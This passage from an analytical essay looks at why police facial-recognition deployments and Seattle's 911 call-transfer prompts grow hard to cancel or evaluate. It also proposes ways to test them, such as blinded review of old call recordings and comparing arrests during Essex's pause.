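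Organisations also become invested in a tool they have worked to introduce. British Transport Police described the move into the Underground as the result of months of work with Transport for London, the Rail Delivery Group, the Department for Transport and the Mayor's Office. Much of that work must have been done while the cameras were finding nobody. The prospect of disappointing four partners may have made the move harder to cancel, though the force has not said so.

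A tool can spread to new uses before anyone has finished testing it in its original use. Sayre wanted to extend the prompts to more serious calls, and Statewatch reports that in mid-May 2026 London's police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time. Results from a shopping street don't show how the technology will perform in a crowd of demonstrators, and each new use makes a tool harder to remove.

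The last obstacle is that once every call goes through the software, a city loses its baseline, because it has no current calls handled without the software to compare. Seattle only partly fits this pattern, because it stopped tracking the nurses' ambulances more than a year before the prompts began. The prompts have since moved more callers into the untracked group.

Some of that baseline may be recoverable. The University of Washington is evaluating the program, and Seattle has long recorded its 911 calls. If the old recordings survive, clinicians could listen to a random sample from before and after December 2023 and judge who needed an ambulance quickly, without knowing which calls had prompted a transfer. That would show whether most of the extra transfers involved people who could safely wait.

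Essex could more easily test Corsight's claim that officers could not have done as well without the cameras, because the force paused its use of them. It could compare how many wanted people its officers found during the pause with how many they found before and after. The comparison would need to allow for changes in staffing and in the number of people wanted, but it would be a fair first test.
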